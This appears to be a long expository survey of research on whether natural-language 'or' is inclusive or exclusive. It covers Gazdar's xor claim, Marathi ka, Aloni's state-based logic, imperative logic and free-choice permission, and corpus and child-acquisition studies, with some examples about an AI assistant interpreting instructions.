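Gazdar claimed in 1979 that no language has a word that means exclusive "or" (xor). Katzir and Singh offer an explanation in *A Note on the Absence of XOR in Natural Language*. If true is 1 and false is 0, "and" returns the lowest value among the statements it joins, and "or" returns the highest. Katzir and Singh propose that simple words of this type can only pick out a lowest or a highest value. On this proposal, no simple word can express xor, because xor has to return 0 when both statements are true, and the lowest and highest values are then both 1.

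Swanson, in *Structurally Defined Alternatives and Lexicalizations of XOR*, objects that English has short words with a very similar meaning. "Optional" means permitted but not required, and "intermittently" means sometimes but not always. These words show that a single word can have "but not all" as part of its literal meaning, though they aren't counterexamples to Gazdar because they don't join sentences.

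Latin *aut* fails Grice's negation test for exclusive "or", although textbooks used to give it as an example, with *vel* as the inclusive "or". *Nemo timebat tribunos aut plebes* means that nobody feared either the magistrates or the mob. Pelletier suggests that Latin writers chose *aut* when they expected only one disjunct to be true. If so, *aut* signaled that expectation, and a sentence with *aut* would still be true if both disjuncts were true.

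Spector claimed that French *soit ... soit* forces the exclusive reading in simple sentences, and the linguist Anna Szabolcsi made a similar claim about Hungarian *vagy ... vagy*. The negation test doesn't work for the French form, which is ungrammatical under "not", but Spector attributed the exclusive reading to the silent operator rather than to xor. Both claims may be too strong. In *Exclusivity and exhaustivity of disjunction(s)*, Nicolae, Petrenco and colleagues found that every form they tested in five languages, including *soit ... soit*, allowed an inclusive reading, though they didn't test Hungarian.

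The most direct challenge to Gazdar comes from Marathi, a language of western India with two words for "or", *kĩwa* and *ka*. Kulkarni's *Exclusive disjunction and uncertainty in Marathi* argues that *ka* can only be exclusive. With *kĩwa*, "Sita does not like movies or plays" means that she likes neither. With *ka*, it means that there is one of the two that she doesn't like. "She gave every kid a chocolate or a biscuit" with *kĩwa* allows some children to get chocolates and others biscuits, whereas with *ka* it means that they all got chocolates or all got biscuits.

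These examples don't show that *ka* means xor. Under "not", xor would mean that Sita likes both or neither, which isn't the reading Kulkarni reports. In both examples, *ka* behaves as though it joined two whole sentences, as in "Sita doesn't like movies, or Sita doesn't like plays". Szabolcsi found that the ordinary words for "or" in Hungarian, Russian, Italian and French behave the same way under negation, and linguists don't conclude from this that those words are exclusive.

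Kulkarni doesn't think that *ka* means xor either. On Kulkarni's analysis, a speaker who uses *ka* believes that A or B is true, knows that they aren't both true, and is unsure which one is. A grandfather who can't remember where a story took place would use *ka* to say that he was living in Pune or Mumbai at the time, and *kĩwa* would be odd. Kulkarni therefore revises Gazdar's claim to say that no language has a word for the logical operator xor. On this analysis, "not both" is part of what *ka* means, but so is the speaker's uncertainty, which doesn't suit every use of "or". For example, *ka* is odd in "You can go by bus or by taxi", where the speaker is offering a choice. If orders work the same way, a Marathi speaker who didn't mind whether Dana or Priya got the report would not use *ka*.

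### Logics that evaluate sets of possibilities

A nonclassical account changes the literal meaning of "or" more thoroughly, by changing what sentences are evaluated against. In standard logic, a sentence is true or false in a possible world, which is one complete way things could be. *N∅thing is Logical* (Aloni 2025) instead uses a logic in which a set of worlds, called a state, supports or does not support a sentence. The state represents everything someone considers possible.

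The sentence "The report went to Ana or Ben" can be evaluated in four worlds, in which the report went to Ana only, to Ben only, to both or to neither. A state is a set of these worlds, and it supports "It went to Ana" if the report went to Ana in every world in the set. A state supports the "or" sentence if it can be divided into two parts, which may overlap, one supporting "It went to Ana" and the other supporting "It went to Ben".

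So far, one of the two parts may be empty. An empty set supports every simple sentence, since it contains no world where the sentence is false. If someone is certain that only Ana got the report, their state therefore supports "Ana or Ben", with nothing in Ben's part. Aloni calls this a zero-model. She hypothesizes that people tend to overlook zero-models because absent things are hard to think about, and she calls this tendency neglect-zero. For example, a row of white squares makes "Less than three squares are black" true, but it isn't the first picture that comes to mind.

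To represent this tendency, Aloni adds a requirement that no part may be empty, so the "or" sentence requires both options to be live possibilities. *State-based Modal Logics for Free Choice* (2023) explains that this requirement rules out only zero-models. Aloni regards it as a bias in how people interpret sentences, so the literal meaning is still the ordinary inclusive one.

Neglect-zero does not produce "not both". If someone is certain that Ana and Ben both got the report, the state contains only the world where both did, and that world can serve as both parts because the parts may overlap. Aloni uses this to explain why preschool children sometimes understand "or" as "and". Like adults, they overlook zero-models, but they have trouble keeping two alternatives in mind, so they are left with the world where both are true. For adults, Aloni still treats "not both" as a scalar implicature.

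Pinton (2023), in *Exclusive Disjunction in BSML*, a set of slides for a talk, goes a step further and makes "or" exclusive by definition. (BSML is the name of Aloni's logic.) The state must divide into two nonempty parts, one supporting "Ana and not Ben" and the other "Ben and not Ana". The table compares the three definitions:

| Worlds in the state | Inclusive "or" | With neglect-zero | Pinton's "or" |
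|---|---|---|---|
| Ana only | supported | not supported | not supported |
| Ana only; Ben only | supported | supported | supported |
| Both | supported | supported | not supported |
| Ana only; Ben only; both | supported | supported | not supported |

Pinton's best evidence is the kind of sentence Hurford started with. On Pinton's account, "Pierre lives in Paris or France" requires some possible worlds where Pierre lives in Paris but not in France, and there are none. The sentence is therefore a contradiction, and no separate principle about redundancy is needed to explain why it sounds odd. Xor in standard logic would instead make it mean that Pierre lives in France but not in Paris.

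The definition also covers a case that Hurford's principle misses. "Pierre lives in Paris and is married, or he lives in France and is single" sounds odd, though neither side of the "or" entails the other. The first part in Pinton's definition must support "Paris and married" and reject "France and single". In this logic, a state rejects an "and" sentence by dividing into two parts, one rejecting each side of the "and". The part that rejects "France" would have to contain worlds where Pierre lives in Paris but not in France, so the sentence fails for the same reason as before.

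Pinton thinks linguists gave up on exclusive "or" because of the three-disjunct problem, and shows that the new definition avoids it. For "Ana, Ben or Cy", the worlds in the part for Cy must support "Cy" and reject "Ana or Ben". Pinton takes rejecting "Ana or Ben" to mean that neither got the email, which excludes the world where all three got it. With xor, rejecting "Ana or Ben" would mean that both or neither got it, which would allow that world. The solution therefore depends on how negation is defined rather than on the use of states. An ordinary truth table would also give "exactly one" if it assigned no value to "Ana or Ben" when both are true.

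But the same treatment of negation makes a normal sentence, "Ana or Ben, or both", contradictory. The worlds in the part for "both" would have to support "both" and reject "Ana or Ben". Rejecting "Ana or Ben" now means that neither got the email, so no world can meet the two conditions together. Hurford had used this same sentence pattern to argue for an exclusive "or".

Pinton lists several other problems. The definition wrongly rejects "John lives in Paris or in France but not in Paris". It also turns "You may buy a newspaper, or you may rent a movie" into a statement that only one of these is allowed, when people normally take both to be allowed. And in an experiment by Degano, Marty and colleagues, people used "or" for a box that might have contained both a yellow ball and a blue one. In the published version, according to Aloni, participants accepted an "or" sentence 95% of the time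 when one disjunct was certain and the other was possible, and 44% of the time when the other was impossible. Neglect-zero predicts this drop. But both disjuncts may be true in the first case, so the sentence isn't supported under Pinton's definition. Pinton ends by considering whether exclusivity might come from conversational principles after all.

### Under "not" and inside "every file that is ..."

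If "not both" is part of the literal meaning of "or", it should remain when "or" is part of a larger phrase. An implicature can disappear there, so such phrases are useful for comparing the accounts. The table applies each account to two instructions, assuming that literal meanings are the same in orders as in statements.

| Meaning of "or" | "Don't email Dana or Priya" | "Delete every file that is a draft or a duplicate" |
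|---|---|---|
| Xor | Emailing both complies, and so does emailing neither | Spares files that are both |
| Inclusive, with neglect-zero | Email neither | Deletes files that are both |
| Pinton's "or" | Email neither, on the assumption that emailing both was never an option | Assumes that no file is both, or doesn't cover those that are |

Xor gives an absurd result for the first instruction, as expected from Grice's argument from negation. Neglect-zero avoids this problem because Aloni's logic has separate rules for supporting and rejecting a sentence, and a state rejects "A or B" when it rejects both A and B. The ban on empty parts makes no difference under a single "not".

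Pinton avoids the absurd result by treating "not both" as a presupposition, something a speaker takes for granted and that normally survives negation. Someone who says "He doesn't know that it's raining" still takes for granted that it is raining. In the same way, someone who says "I didn't see John or Mary" would deny seeing either of them and take for granted that seeing both was not a possibility. Pinton's evidence is that a speaker can say "I didn't see John OR Mary. I saw both!" with heavy stress on "or". The stress is needed to reject the presupposition, much as a speaker can stress "know" in "He doesn't KNOW that the earth is flat, he merely believes it". But Grice's side can say that the speaker is objecting to the word "or", which would not require "not both" to be part of its meaning.

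Pinton's account has more trouble with the second instruction. The last row of the table shows what follows if the presupposition also survives inside a description. On either version, the user has not clearly told the assistant to delete a file that is both a draft and a duplicate. Tarski's bookstore notice about teachers and college students has the same form, and Tarski, as quoted by Aloni, thought its "or" was "undoubtedly" inclusive. If "or" were always exclusive, a teacher who is also a student could not be sure of getting the discount.

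## Orders and permissions that contain "or"

Most of the arguments about "or" concern statements and rely on truth. An entailment preserves truth, and Grice's hearer asks which stronger sentence the speaker believes to be true. An assistant can obey or disobey an order, but the order itself is neither true nor false.

Vranas (2010) describes the resulting puzzle, which philosophers call Jørgensen's dilemma. Logic seems to deal only with things that can be true or false, yet some orders clearly follow from others. Vranas (2011), *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, gives the example of an exam with six questions. The instructions are to answer exactly three questions, not to answer both 3 and 5, and to answer at least one even-numbered question. A student can work out that the last instruction is redundant, because answering three questions without an even-numbered one would mean answering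 1, 3 and 5.

One way to handle such cases is to replace truth with compliance. Aloni and Ciardelli's *A logical account of free choice imperatives* calls a complete way of behaving a "conduct". For the report there are four: the assistant sends it to Dana only, to Priya only, to both or to neither. An order X then entails an order Y if every conduct that complies with X also complies with Y. (Conditional orders need an extra category. An assistant told "If the client calls, email Dana or Priya" has neither satisfied nor violated the order if the client never calls. Vranas would say it has avoided the order.) Compliance is enough to explain the exam, but it gives the wrong result for "or".

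### Ross's paradox

In 1941 the philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that anyone who complies with "Post this letter" also complies with "Post this letter or burn it". By the compliance test, the first order entails the second. But someone told to post a letter would not conclude that they had been told to post it or burn it.

The same step is harmless in a statement. "I posted the letter" entails "I posted it or burned it", which is strange to say but still true. With an order, the hearer might act on the conclusion. Suppose a user tells an assistant to send a report to Dana, and the assistant passes the job to a second AI agent as "Send the report to Dana or Priya". The agent sends it to Priya, which complies with the order it received but doesn't fulfill the user's request.

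Some inferences from one order to another are valid, such as the one from "Do not post or burn this letter" to "Do not post this letter". The logician Frank Veltman found a related problem. One doctor tells a patient to drink milk or apple juice, and another tells the same patient not to drink milk. The patient could comply with both by drinking apple juice, yet the doctors seem to disagree.

Aloni and Ciardelli explain both cases by saying that an order with "or" also offers options. "Post this letter or burn it" offers the option of burning the letter, which "Post this letter" does not. The doctor who recommended milk or apple juice gave the patient the option of drinking milk, which the other doctor forbade.

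### Williams and Hare on permission to choose

The philosophers Bernard Williams and R. M. Hare disagreed about whether this offer is part of giving the order. Williams argues that it is in a 1963 article reprinted in *Problems of the Self*. An order to do x or y allows the hearer not to do x, as long as they do y. This would be useless if y were forbidden, so the speaker must permit y, and by the same reasoning must permit x. Williams calls these permissions the order's permissive presuppositions. They don't include permission to do both, because speakers often want only one of the actions done, and sometimes doing both is impossible.

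Williams concludes that "Do x or y; do not do x; so do y" can't be an inference that the speaker makes. The first order permits the hearer to do x and the second withdraws that permission, so the speaker must have changed their mind. A speaker who wanted y all along could have ordered y. The hearer may already have done x, in which case the speaker will be disappointed even though the hearer obeyed. With statements, the speaker may simply have learned more, as when someone says that the report is with Dana or Priya and later that it isn't with Dana.

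The hearer can still reason about what to do. Williams imagines someone who hears orders from several sources over a radio and wants to obey them all. They can work out that they must do y, because doing x would satisfy one order but break another. Williams counts this as reasoning about obligations, not as inferring an order from other orders. AI assistants are often in this position. If a user asks an assistant to email a report to Dana or Priya, and the company that runs the assistant has told it never to email Dana, the assistant can conclude that it should email Priya without supposing that anyone has changed their mind.

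Hare replied in 1967 that the permissions are conversational implicatures, which a speaker can cancel. In his example, a commander orders a driver to take one of two roads, but adds that he isn't yet specifying which or authorising the driver to take a particular one. The driver is to ask for further orders before the roads divide. The order contains "or" but doesn't let the driver choose. If Hare is right, the step from "Post the letter" to "Post it or burn it" could be logically valid but misleading, like the same step between statements.

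In a note from 1972, Williams answers that he never claimed the permissions were entailments. He had compared "Do x, but I do not permit you to do x" to saying something and adding that you don't believe it. Neither is a logical contradiction, but nobody can seriously say either. So the permissions could be impossible to cancel even if they aren't entailments. The commander hasn't yet authorised the driver to take either road, so Williams concludes that the commander hasn't yet ordered him to take one of them.

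This seems too strict. The driver has learned that he must stay off every other road. The traveller in Kaufmann's example, who is told to take the bus or the tram by someone who can't remember which, is in much the same position. An "or" in an instruction can narrow down what the hearer should do without leaving the choice to them.

*Is Imperative Inference Impossible?* (2012) agrees with Hare in treating the permissions like implicatures, and adds that they can change without the speaker changing their mind. Vranas's exam illustrates this. By Williams's reasoning, "Answer exactly three questions" permits a student to answer 1, 3 and 5, and the next instruction takes that permission away. No student would think the examiner had changed their mind. People read instructions on the same page together, and an assistant should presumably do this with instructions in a single prompt.

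### Why standard modal logic misses free choice

The same puzzle about options arises with permissions. Barker's *Free choice permission as resource-sensitive reasoning* (2010) compares "You may eat an apple or a pear" with "You ate an apple or a pear". The hearer can conclude from the permission that either fruit is allowed, an inference called free choice. The statement about the past doesn't tell the hearer which fruit they ate.

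In standard modal logic, ◇A means "A is allowed". ◇A is true if A happens in at least one acceptable world, meaning a way things could go without breaking any rules. If there is an acceptable world where the hearer eats an apple, then ◇(apple ∨ pear) is true, even if eating a pear would always break a rule. The formula therefore doesn't imply ◇pear.

Standard modal logic also includes a theorem that Barker (2012), in *Imperatives denote actions*, labels "Disaster":

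◇A → ◇(A ∨ B)

If you may eat an apple, it follows that you may eat an apple or a pear. This is Ross's paradox for permissions. Adding free choice as an extra rule makes things worse. Suppose an assistant may email Dana:

1. The assistant may email Dana.
2. By the theorem, it may email Dana or delete the archive.
3. By free choice, it may delete the archive.

If free choice were simply added to standard deontic logic, any single permission would permit everything. A logic that includes free choice therefore has to change something else, such as the meaning of "or" or "may". Aloni's logic changes the interpretation of "or" by allowing no empty parts, and free choice follows.

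### Permission as a limited resource

Barker's solution treats permission as something that can run out. It uses linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, and follows an unpublished proposal by Lokhorst. A proof in linear logic has to use each assumption exactly once, whereas a proof in ordinary logic can use an assumption any number of times or not at all.

Linear logic has two ways of combining options, which differ in who chooses. Suppose a cook has enough eggs and sugar for a meringue or an angel food cake, but not for both. If the guest chooses, the cook is offering "meringue & cake". If the cook chooses, the offer is "meringue ⊕ cake", and the cook can promise this while knowing how to make only one of them.

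To express permission, Barker uses δ (pronounced "yay") for "all things are as required", and ⊸ for linear logic's version of "if ... then". "You may do A" becomes A ⊸ δ, meaning roughly that doing A is compatible with meeting every obligation. The key inference is:

(A ⊕ B) ⊸ δ ⊢ (A ⊸ δ) & (B ⊸ δ)

The symbol ⊢ means that what is on the right follows from what is on the left. In words, if you may do A or B, then you may do A and you may do B, but you have to choose which of these permissions to use. If the hearer does A, that is enough for A ⊕ B, and the permission then gives δ. The same steps work for B, but each proof uses up the permission, and the speaker granted only one. By contrast, someone who says "You may eat an apple and you may also eat a pear" can grant permission to eat two pieces of fruit.

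Free choice follows from Barker's treatment of permission as a kind of conditional, not from counting resources. In ordinary logic too, "If you eat an apple or a pear, all is well" implies that all is well if you eat an apple, and likewise for a pear. Barker says that treating permission this way isn't a neutral assumption, but notes that Japanese normally expresses permission with a conditional phrase like "It's OK if you eat".

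Linear logic also limits what the permission covers. In ordinary logic, "If you eat an apple, all is well" would still guarantee that all is well if you ate an apple and, in Barker's example, killed the postman. A linear proof must use every premise, so the guarantee doesn't extend to doing both. For the same reason, permission to eat an apple or a pear doesn't cover eating both fruits.

Permission to eat an apple or a pear doesn't forbid eating both. Barker distinguishes strong permission, where someone has explicitly allowed an action, from weak permission, where nobody has forbidden it. If you explicitly permit someone to eat an apple and forbid them to eat a pear, you haven't said anything about bananas. Similarly, "You may send the report to Dana or Priya" gives the assistant strong permission to send it to either one, but doesn't explicitly permit or forbid sending it to both.

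Starr (2016) adds in *Expressing permission* that using one option can affect the other. If union members may vote for Anderson or Brady, and a member has voted for Anderson, it doesn't follow that the member may still vote for Brady. Starr says Barker's theory fails to predict this, even though it treats permission as limited. So once an assistant has emailed Dana, the original permission is a poor reason to email Priya as well.

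### Orders as actions

In *Imperatives denote actions*, Barker extends this approach to orders. An order denotes an action, which is a set of pairs of worlds, one before the action and one after it. "Sit down!" pairs the present world with every world that could result from the hearer sitting down, whichever chair they choose. A set of pairs can't be true or false, which fits the fact that orders aren't true or false.

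Barker compares giving an order to handing an idle person a broom and pointing at some dirt. The action doesn't create an obligation by itself. The person works out what the other wants and, if willing, starts sweeping.

This explains Ross's paradox simply. Every pair in "Post the letter" ends with the letter posted. "Post the letter or burn it" also includes pairs that end with the letter burned, so the hearer has more ways to carry out the order than the original order gave them.

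Barker develops the idea using Dynamic Logic, which computer scientists designed for reasoning about programs. It has separate symbols for choosing between two actions (α ∪ β) and doing one after the other (α ; β). Emailing Dana and then Priya is a sequence, so an assistant that does this has done more than choose between them. Doing more is not in itself disobedient, since someone told to sit down can also cross their legs without disobeying.

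### Is free choice an implicature?

Katrin Schulz and Danny Fox argue that free choice is an implicature, so "or" and "may" can keep their standard meanings. The reasoning can go like this. A parent says, "You may eat an apple or a pear," and the child wonders why the parent didn't just say, "You may eat an apple." The parent makes the rules, so presumably knows which fruit is allowed. But mentioning only one fruit would have suggested that the other was forbidden. The child concludes that the parent mentioned both because both are allowed.

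The main evidence for this view comes from negation. "You may not eat an apple or a pear" normally forbids both. If the positive sentence entailed permission for each fruit, its negation should mean only that at least one is forbidden. If that permission is instead an implicature, it could disappear under "not" and leave the stronger ban.

Barker's logic gives only the weaker ban and needs a further step, based on Grice, to reach the full one. A speaker who knew that only apples were forbidden would have said so, so the hearer concludes that both fruits are forbidden. The weaker ban can have the same effect in practice, because a careful child will eat neither fruit if the babysitter forgets which one is forbidden. Starr derives the full ban without the step from Grice, using a theory in which "may" changes people's preferences instead of describing the rules.

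Cancellation is a problem for the implicature view, because an ordinary implicature should be easier to withdraw. Starr imagines a labour representative saying, "Members may vote for Anderson or Brady." The representative can't naturally add "but members may not vote for Anderson". Barker finds the same with an example about fruit, and reports that the result sounds contradictory.

Speakers can remove the free choice reading of "Members may vote for Anderson or Brady" by adding "but I don't know which" or "but I won't tell you which". Starr thinks that this doesn't settle whether free choice is an implicature. The addition could cancel an implicature, or it could show that the speaker meant all along that either members may vote for Anderson or members may vote for Brady.

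Barker has two more objections. "I don't know whether you may have an apple or a pear" can mean that the speaker doesn't know whether you may have the fruit of your choice. The speaker is openly ignorant of the rules, so the hearer can't start from the assumption that the speaker knows them. The other objection is to the result of Fox's calculation, which uses the silent "only":

◇A ∧ ◇B ∧ ¬◇(A ∧ B)

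On an exclusive account of "or", permission to do A or B allows each action but forbids doing both. If a parent has just allowed a child unlimited fruit, adding "You may certainly eat an apple or a pear" should then be contradictory, but it is only a little redundant. In versions of this account by Michael Franke and Robert van Rooij, the ban appears only when certain alternatives are salient.

Whichever theory is right, the inference that either option is allowed is harder to cancel than the inference that choosing both is not. A user can easily write "You may send it to Dana or Priya, or both", but it would be odd to write "You may send it to Dana or Priya, but you may not send it to Dana". Experiments also find differences in how people process the two inferences and in how children acquire them.

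### "Not required" and "forbidden"

The conversational derivation of "not both" works differently for an order than for a statement such as "Asher will order beer or wine". For the report, it goes like this:

1. The user has told the assistant to send the report to at least one of Dana and Priya.
2. The user could have written "Send the report to Dana and Priya". This asks for more work, because the assistant would have to send it to both.
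3. If the user had required both, they would have written "and". It is no harder to type, and an assistant that reads "or" may stop after one email.
4. So the user does not require the assistant to send it to both.

In the Asher example, the hearer also had to assume that the speaker had an opinion about whether Asher would order both drinks. That assumption is safer here because a user who required both emails would normally know it.

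But the conclusion is only that sending it to both is not required. Let O stand for "the user requires that", D for "Dana gets the report" and P for "Priya gets the report". The derivation supports ¬O(D ∧ P). A ban would be O¬(D ∧ P), with the negation inside the requirement. These are different because the user may not mind either way:

| User's attitude to sending it to both | In symbols | Would the user have written "and"? |
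|---|---|---|
| Requires it | O(D ∧ P) | Yes |
| Doesn't mind | ¬O(D ∧ P) and ¬O¬(D ∧ P) | No |
| Forbids it | O¬(D ∧ P) | No |

The user's choice of "or" over "and" rules out only the top row. Asher will either order both drinks or not, so a speaker who has made up their mind must believe one or the other. But a user can know exactly what they want and still be happy with either one email or two.

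The assistant can conclude that doing both is forbidden, and not just unnecessary, only if it assumes that the user would mind. Sometimes this is reasonable, as when someone who writes "Book the nine o'clock or the ten o'clock train" probably doesn't want to pay for two tickets. But the reason is the cost and not the "or", because the assistant shouldn't book a second ticket after "Book the nine o'clock train" either.

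The assistant can't infer much from the absence of "or both" in an order, because the user could also have added "but not both" to rule that out. When the order contains neither phrase, their absence doesn't show whether the user would mind the assistant doing both things.

The silent "only" can produce either result, depending on where it goes. If it applies to the whole requirement, the user requires at least one email and doesn't require both. If it applies only to "Dana or Priya", the user requires exactly one email, which forbids sending two. Nicolae and Sauerland's rule that hearers prefer the strongest reading would favour the reading that forbids two, unless the context conflicts with it. If "or" literally means "exactly one", the ban is part of the order's literal meaning and doesn't depend on a silent "only".

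For Aloni and Ciardelli, an order with "or" means that doing both actions is not required, but it doesn't mean that doing both is forbidden. They describe an order by the set of courses of action it leaves open to the hearer. If the order contains "or", every option in the set must comply with it, and the set must include a way to do each action without the other. In one of their examples, a student told "To get credit for the course, write a paper or give a presentation" can conclude that writing a paper is enough without a presentation.

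For the report, their definition gives these results:

| Order | Options it can leave open |
|---|---|
| "Send it to Dana and Priya" | Both |
| "Send it to Dana or Priya" | Dana only and Priya only, with or without both |
| "Send it to Dana or Priya, or both" | Dana only, Priya only and both |
| "Send it to Dana or Priya, but not both" | Dana only and Priya only |

On this account, the order with "and" doesn't entail the order with "or", because the order with "and" doesn't offer a choice. "And" is therefore not stronger than "or" in the usual logical sense. The conversational derivation still works, because it depends only on the assistant having to do more to follow the order with "and".

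### When the two readings come apart

Someone who designs an AI agent may have to decide in advance what counts as obeying "or". Srinivasan (2025), in *A Mīmāmsā Inspired Framework for Instruction Sequencing in AI Agents*, sets out a formal logic of instructions based on an Indian tradition of interpreting texts. An instruction that offers a choice counts as satisfied if the agent successfully performs either action, and as violated otherwise. An agent that performs both therefore satisfies it. (Srinivasan writes this "or" as ⊕, a symbol that other logicians often use for xor.)

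That rule matches the inclusive reading. In the table below, as in the truth table, the two readings differ only when the report is sent to both people. The last column shows what plain "or" determines under Aloni and Ciardelli's account.

| What the assistant does with "Send the report to Dana or Priya" | Inclusive reading | Exclusive reading | Is this one of the options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it to Dana only | complies | complies | yes |
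| Sends it to Priya only | complies | complies | yes |
| Sends it to both | complies | does not comply | left open |
| Sends it to neither | does not comply | does not comply | no |

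## How people use and understand "or"

Linguists have mostly argued about "or" using sentences they made up. In recorded conversation, speakers seldom seem to care whether both alternatives could be true.

*Why use or?* (Ariel and Mauri, 2018) examines all 1,053 uses of "or" in the Santa Barbara Corpus, a collection of recorded American speech. The work began in 2002, when Ariel tried to sort the 591 uses then available into inclusive and exclusive ones, but could classify only 280, 163 as exclusive and 117 as inclusive. Even for those, Ariel had to rely on general knowledge about which things can be true together, because the speakers gave little sign of having either reading in mind.

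In one instruction from the recordings, a prosecutor tells a witness to "always say yes or no" in court. The "or" looks exclusive for any single question, since nobody can sensibly answer both yes and no, but inclusive across questions, since the witness may say yes to one and no to the next. The prosecutor's next words show that she wants spoken answers instead of "unhunh" or a nod, because the stenographer writes down only words. Answering "I don't know" would therefore do what she wanted, although it fails the instruction on both readings.

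Ariel and Mauri therefore asked a different question about each "or", namely what the speaker was using it to say. They describe six main uses:

| Use | What the speaker means | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category | A kind of thing, with the disjuncts as examples | "Who was the king or queen?", meaning the monarch | 254 (24.1%) |
| Choice | Which of these is it? | Asking whether to clear the table or leave the mess | 120 (11.4%) |
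| Conjunctive | Both, or any one of them | Something is an opportunity "for mathematics or for science" | 80 (7.6%) |
| Raised options | Perhaps this, perhaps that, perhaps neither | A seller naming radio stations that a tape recorder might pick up | 57 (5.4%) |
| Exhaustive | These and nothing else | "Either a heart attack or an aneurysm" | 38 (3.7%) |
| Narrowed | One of these, but the speaker doesn't say which | A neighbour works at one of three film studios, "I forgot which one" | 5 (0.5%) |

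The other 499 uses include self-corrections and set phrases such as "or something" and "or so".

The last row is surprisingly small. The whole collection contains only five sentences of this kind, even though most of the sentences linguists use to explain "not both", such as "Asher will order beer or wine", belong in that row.

The first row matters more for instructions. Another example, translated from Hebrew, warns the owner of an appliance not to put it on the edge of a table or a bench. Ariel and Mauri take this to cover any surface with an unprotected edge, so putting the appliance on the edge of a shelf would also go against the warning. Similarly, a user who asks an assistant to flag invoices that are late or unsigned may want it to flag invoices with any problem. Neither the inclusive nor the exclusive reading covers an invoice whose only problem is a wrong total.

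Ariel and Mauri test what a speaker meant by reporting the remark and adding "that is to say" with a paraphrase. For the neighbour who works at a film studio, "that is to say, at one of them" reports the remark faithfully, but "that is to say, possibly at any of them but not at all three" doesn't, even though it is surely true. They conclude that speakers usually aren't trying to convey "not both", even though a hearer could safely infer it. There are exceptions, such as when an Israeli politician said "Either security or welfare" to a public that wanted both, and meant to rule out having both.

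These judgements are the weak part of the study, since only students and colleagues informally checked them. In a questionnaire, 60 English speakers read a remark about someone who was fed up with news reports of "a corrupt man, or a scandal breaking out", and 89.1% preferred a reply about how depressing the news is to a reply about "both of those things". This is good evidence for the category use, but it doesn't test the "not both" reading. Recordings also can't show what a listener silently concluded.

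### Alternatives that rule each other out

"Or" often seems exclusive, even if speakers seldom mean to exclude "both". One explanation is that the disjuncts often can't both be true anyway. This explanation requires neither an implicature nor a special sense of "or". The philosopher W. V. O. Quine wrote in 1950 that when two disjuncts exclude each other, it makes no difference whether "or" also excludes "both".

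Pelletier used this observation to argue against an exclusive "or". *The role of incompatible disjuncts in the acquisition of disjunction*, by Bleotu, Bîlbîie and colleagues, discusses a 2006 manuscript in which Geurts used the same observation to explain how hearers interpret "or". Anyone who hears that Jill is in Amsterdam or Berlin knows that she can't be in two cities at once, so they don't have to wonder why the speaker didn't say "and".

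*Insights into pragmatic strengthening from a new training paradigm* (Bade, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reports that Geurts later extended this to disjuncts that could both be true. A speaker who says "A or B" has already conveyed that they don't know whether A is true and don't know whether B is true, so it makes little sense for the hearer to imagine that the speaker might have said "A and B". On this view, the hearer judges how likely it is that both are true.

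Speech to children fits the explanation. Masoud Jasbi and colleagues went through recordings of adults talking to children and marked each "or" for intonation and for whether the disjuncts were compatible. They counted disjuncts as incompatible if replacing "or" with "and" made the sentence contradictory, as it does in "The ball is in my room or in your room" but not in "I'll get tea or coffee." Bleotu and colleagues report that exclusive uses tended to have incompatible disjuncts, or a pitch that rose and then fell, as in "Wanna stay or wanna go?" A rule that treats "or" as exclusive when either cue is present, and as inclusive otherwise, was right about 80% of the time. A child could learn this rule without knowing about implicatures. An assistant that reads typed instructions can use only the incompatibility cue.

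In 2025 Felton and Jasbi measured how compatibility affects adults' interpretation of "or". One group of participants rated how likely it was that someone had brought, for example, both pizza and pasta to a party. A second group read that John had brought pizza or pasta and rated how possible it was that he had brought both. The less likely a pair seemed to the first group, the more exclusively the second group read the "or". But compatibility didn't explain all of the variation, and Bleotu and colleagues take the rest as a sign that an implicature also contributes.

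Both groups judged statements. For an instruction, the equivalent would be how likely someone is to want both things done. If the result carries over, the "or" in "Book the nine o'clock or the ten o'clock train" should seem much more exclusive than the "or" in "Send the report to Dana or Priya".

### Children and the curtain

Bleotu and colleagues tested whether incompatible disjuncts change how Romanian children understand "fie ... fie", which is roughly "either ... or". Participants heard a sentence such as "The girl played either with a bunny or with a hamster" and chose between two visible pictures and a third behind a curtain, which they were to choose if neither visible picture fitted. One visible picture showed the girl with only one of the animals in one session and with both in another session a month apart.

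Someone who reads the sentence exclusively should accept the picture with one animal and choose the curtain over the picture with two. Some children do the reverse because they understand "or" as "and". After exclusions, the results covered 23 children aged five to six and 16 adults:

| Group and type of disjunct | Inclusive | Exclusive | As "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, compatible | 0 | 16 | 0 |
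| Adults, incompatible | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Children, compatible | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| Children, incompatible | 0 | 23 | 0 |

The incompatible sentences included one about a squirrel at the top or the bottom of a tree and one about a girl who dressed as a fairy or a firefighter. Wearing both outfits at once is unlikely but possible. For both kinds of sentence, the children chose the picture with one disjunct about 89% of the time.

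The large change in the bottom row is hard to interpret. No picture can show a squirrel at the top and the bottom of a tree at once, so the session with "both" pictures used only compatible disjuncts. A child who understood "or" inclusively would also choose the squirrel at the top. The result therefore shows that the children stopped reading "or" as "and" when "and" made no sense, but not that they had started to read "or" exclusively for any reason beyond knowing that a squirrel can't be in both places at once. Bleotu and colleagues leave open whether the children used world knowledge alone or whether the incompatibility helped them draw an implicature.

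The adults' responses are hard to explain by incompatibility alone. A girl can easily play with both a bunny and a hamster, yet all 16 adults rejected the picture of her playing with both. The curtain may have made rejection easier, because it let them hold out for a better picture without calling the sentence false.

### Letters on a blackboard

Experiments with arbitrary materials avoid the problem of world knowledge, because nobody has expectations about whether a Q and an R will appear together. In older studies of this kind, adults often read "or" inclusively. In a 1973 study by Scott Paris, adults saw slides of, for example, a boy on a bicycle and a dog lying down, and about 75% accepted a sentence that joined the two descriptions with "or". In 1980 Jonathan Evans and Stephen Newstead found that 57% accepted "Either there is a P or a 4" when both were present. In 1981 Martin Braine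 and Barbara Rumain found that adults split evenly on whether to accept an "or" statement about a box that held both a cat and a frog.

Noveck, Chierchia and colleagues (2002), in *Linguistic-pragmatic factors in interpreting disjunctions*, suspected that the difficulty of such tasks kept people from drawing implicatures, so they used simpler puzzles in French about letters on a hidden blackboard. In the main puzzle, participants read "If there is a P then there is a Q and an R" and "There is a P", then judged the conclusion "There is a Q or an R". This follows if "or" is inclusive, since both letters are there, but 15 of the 20 participants rejected it.

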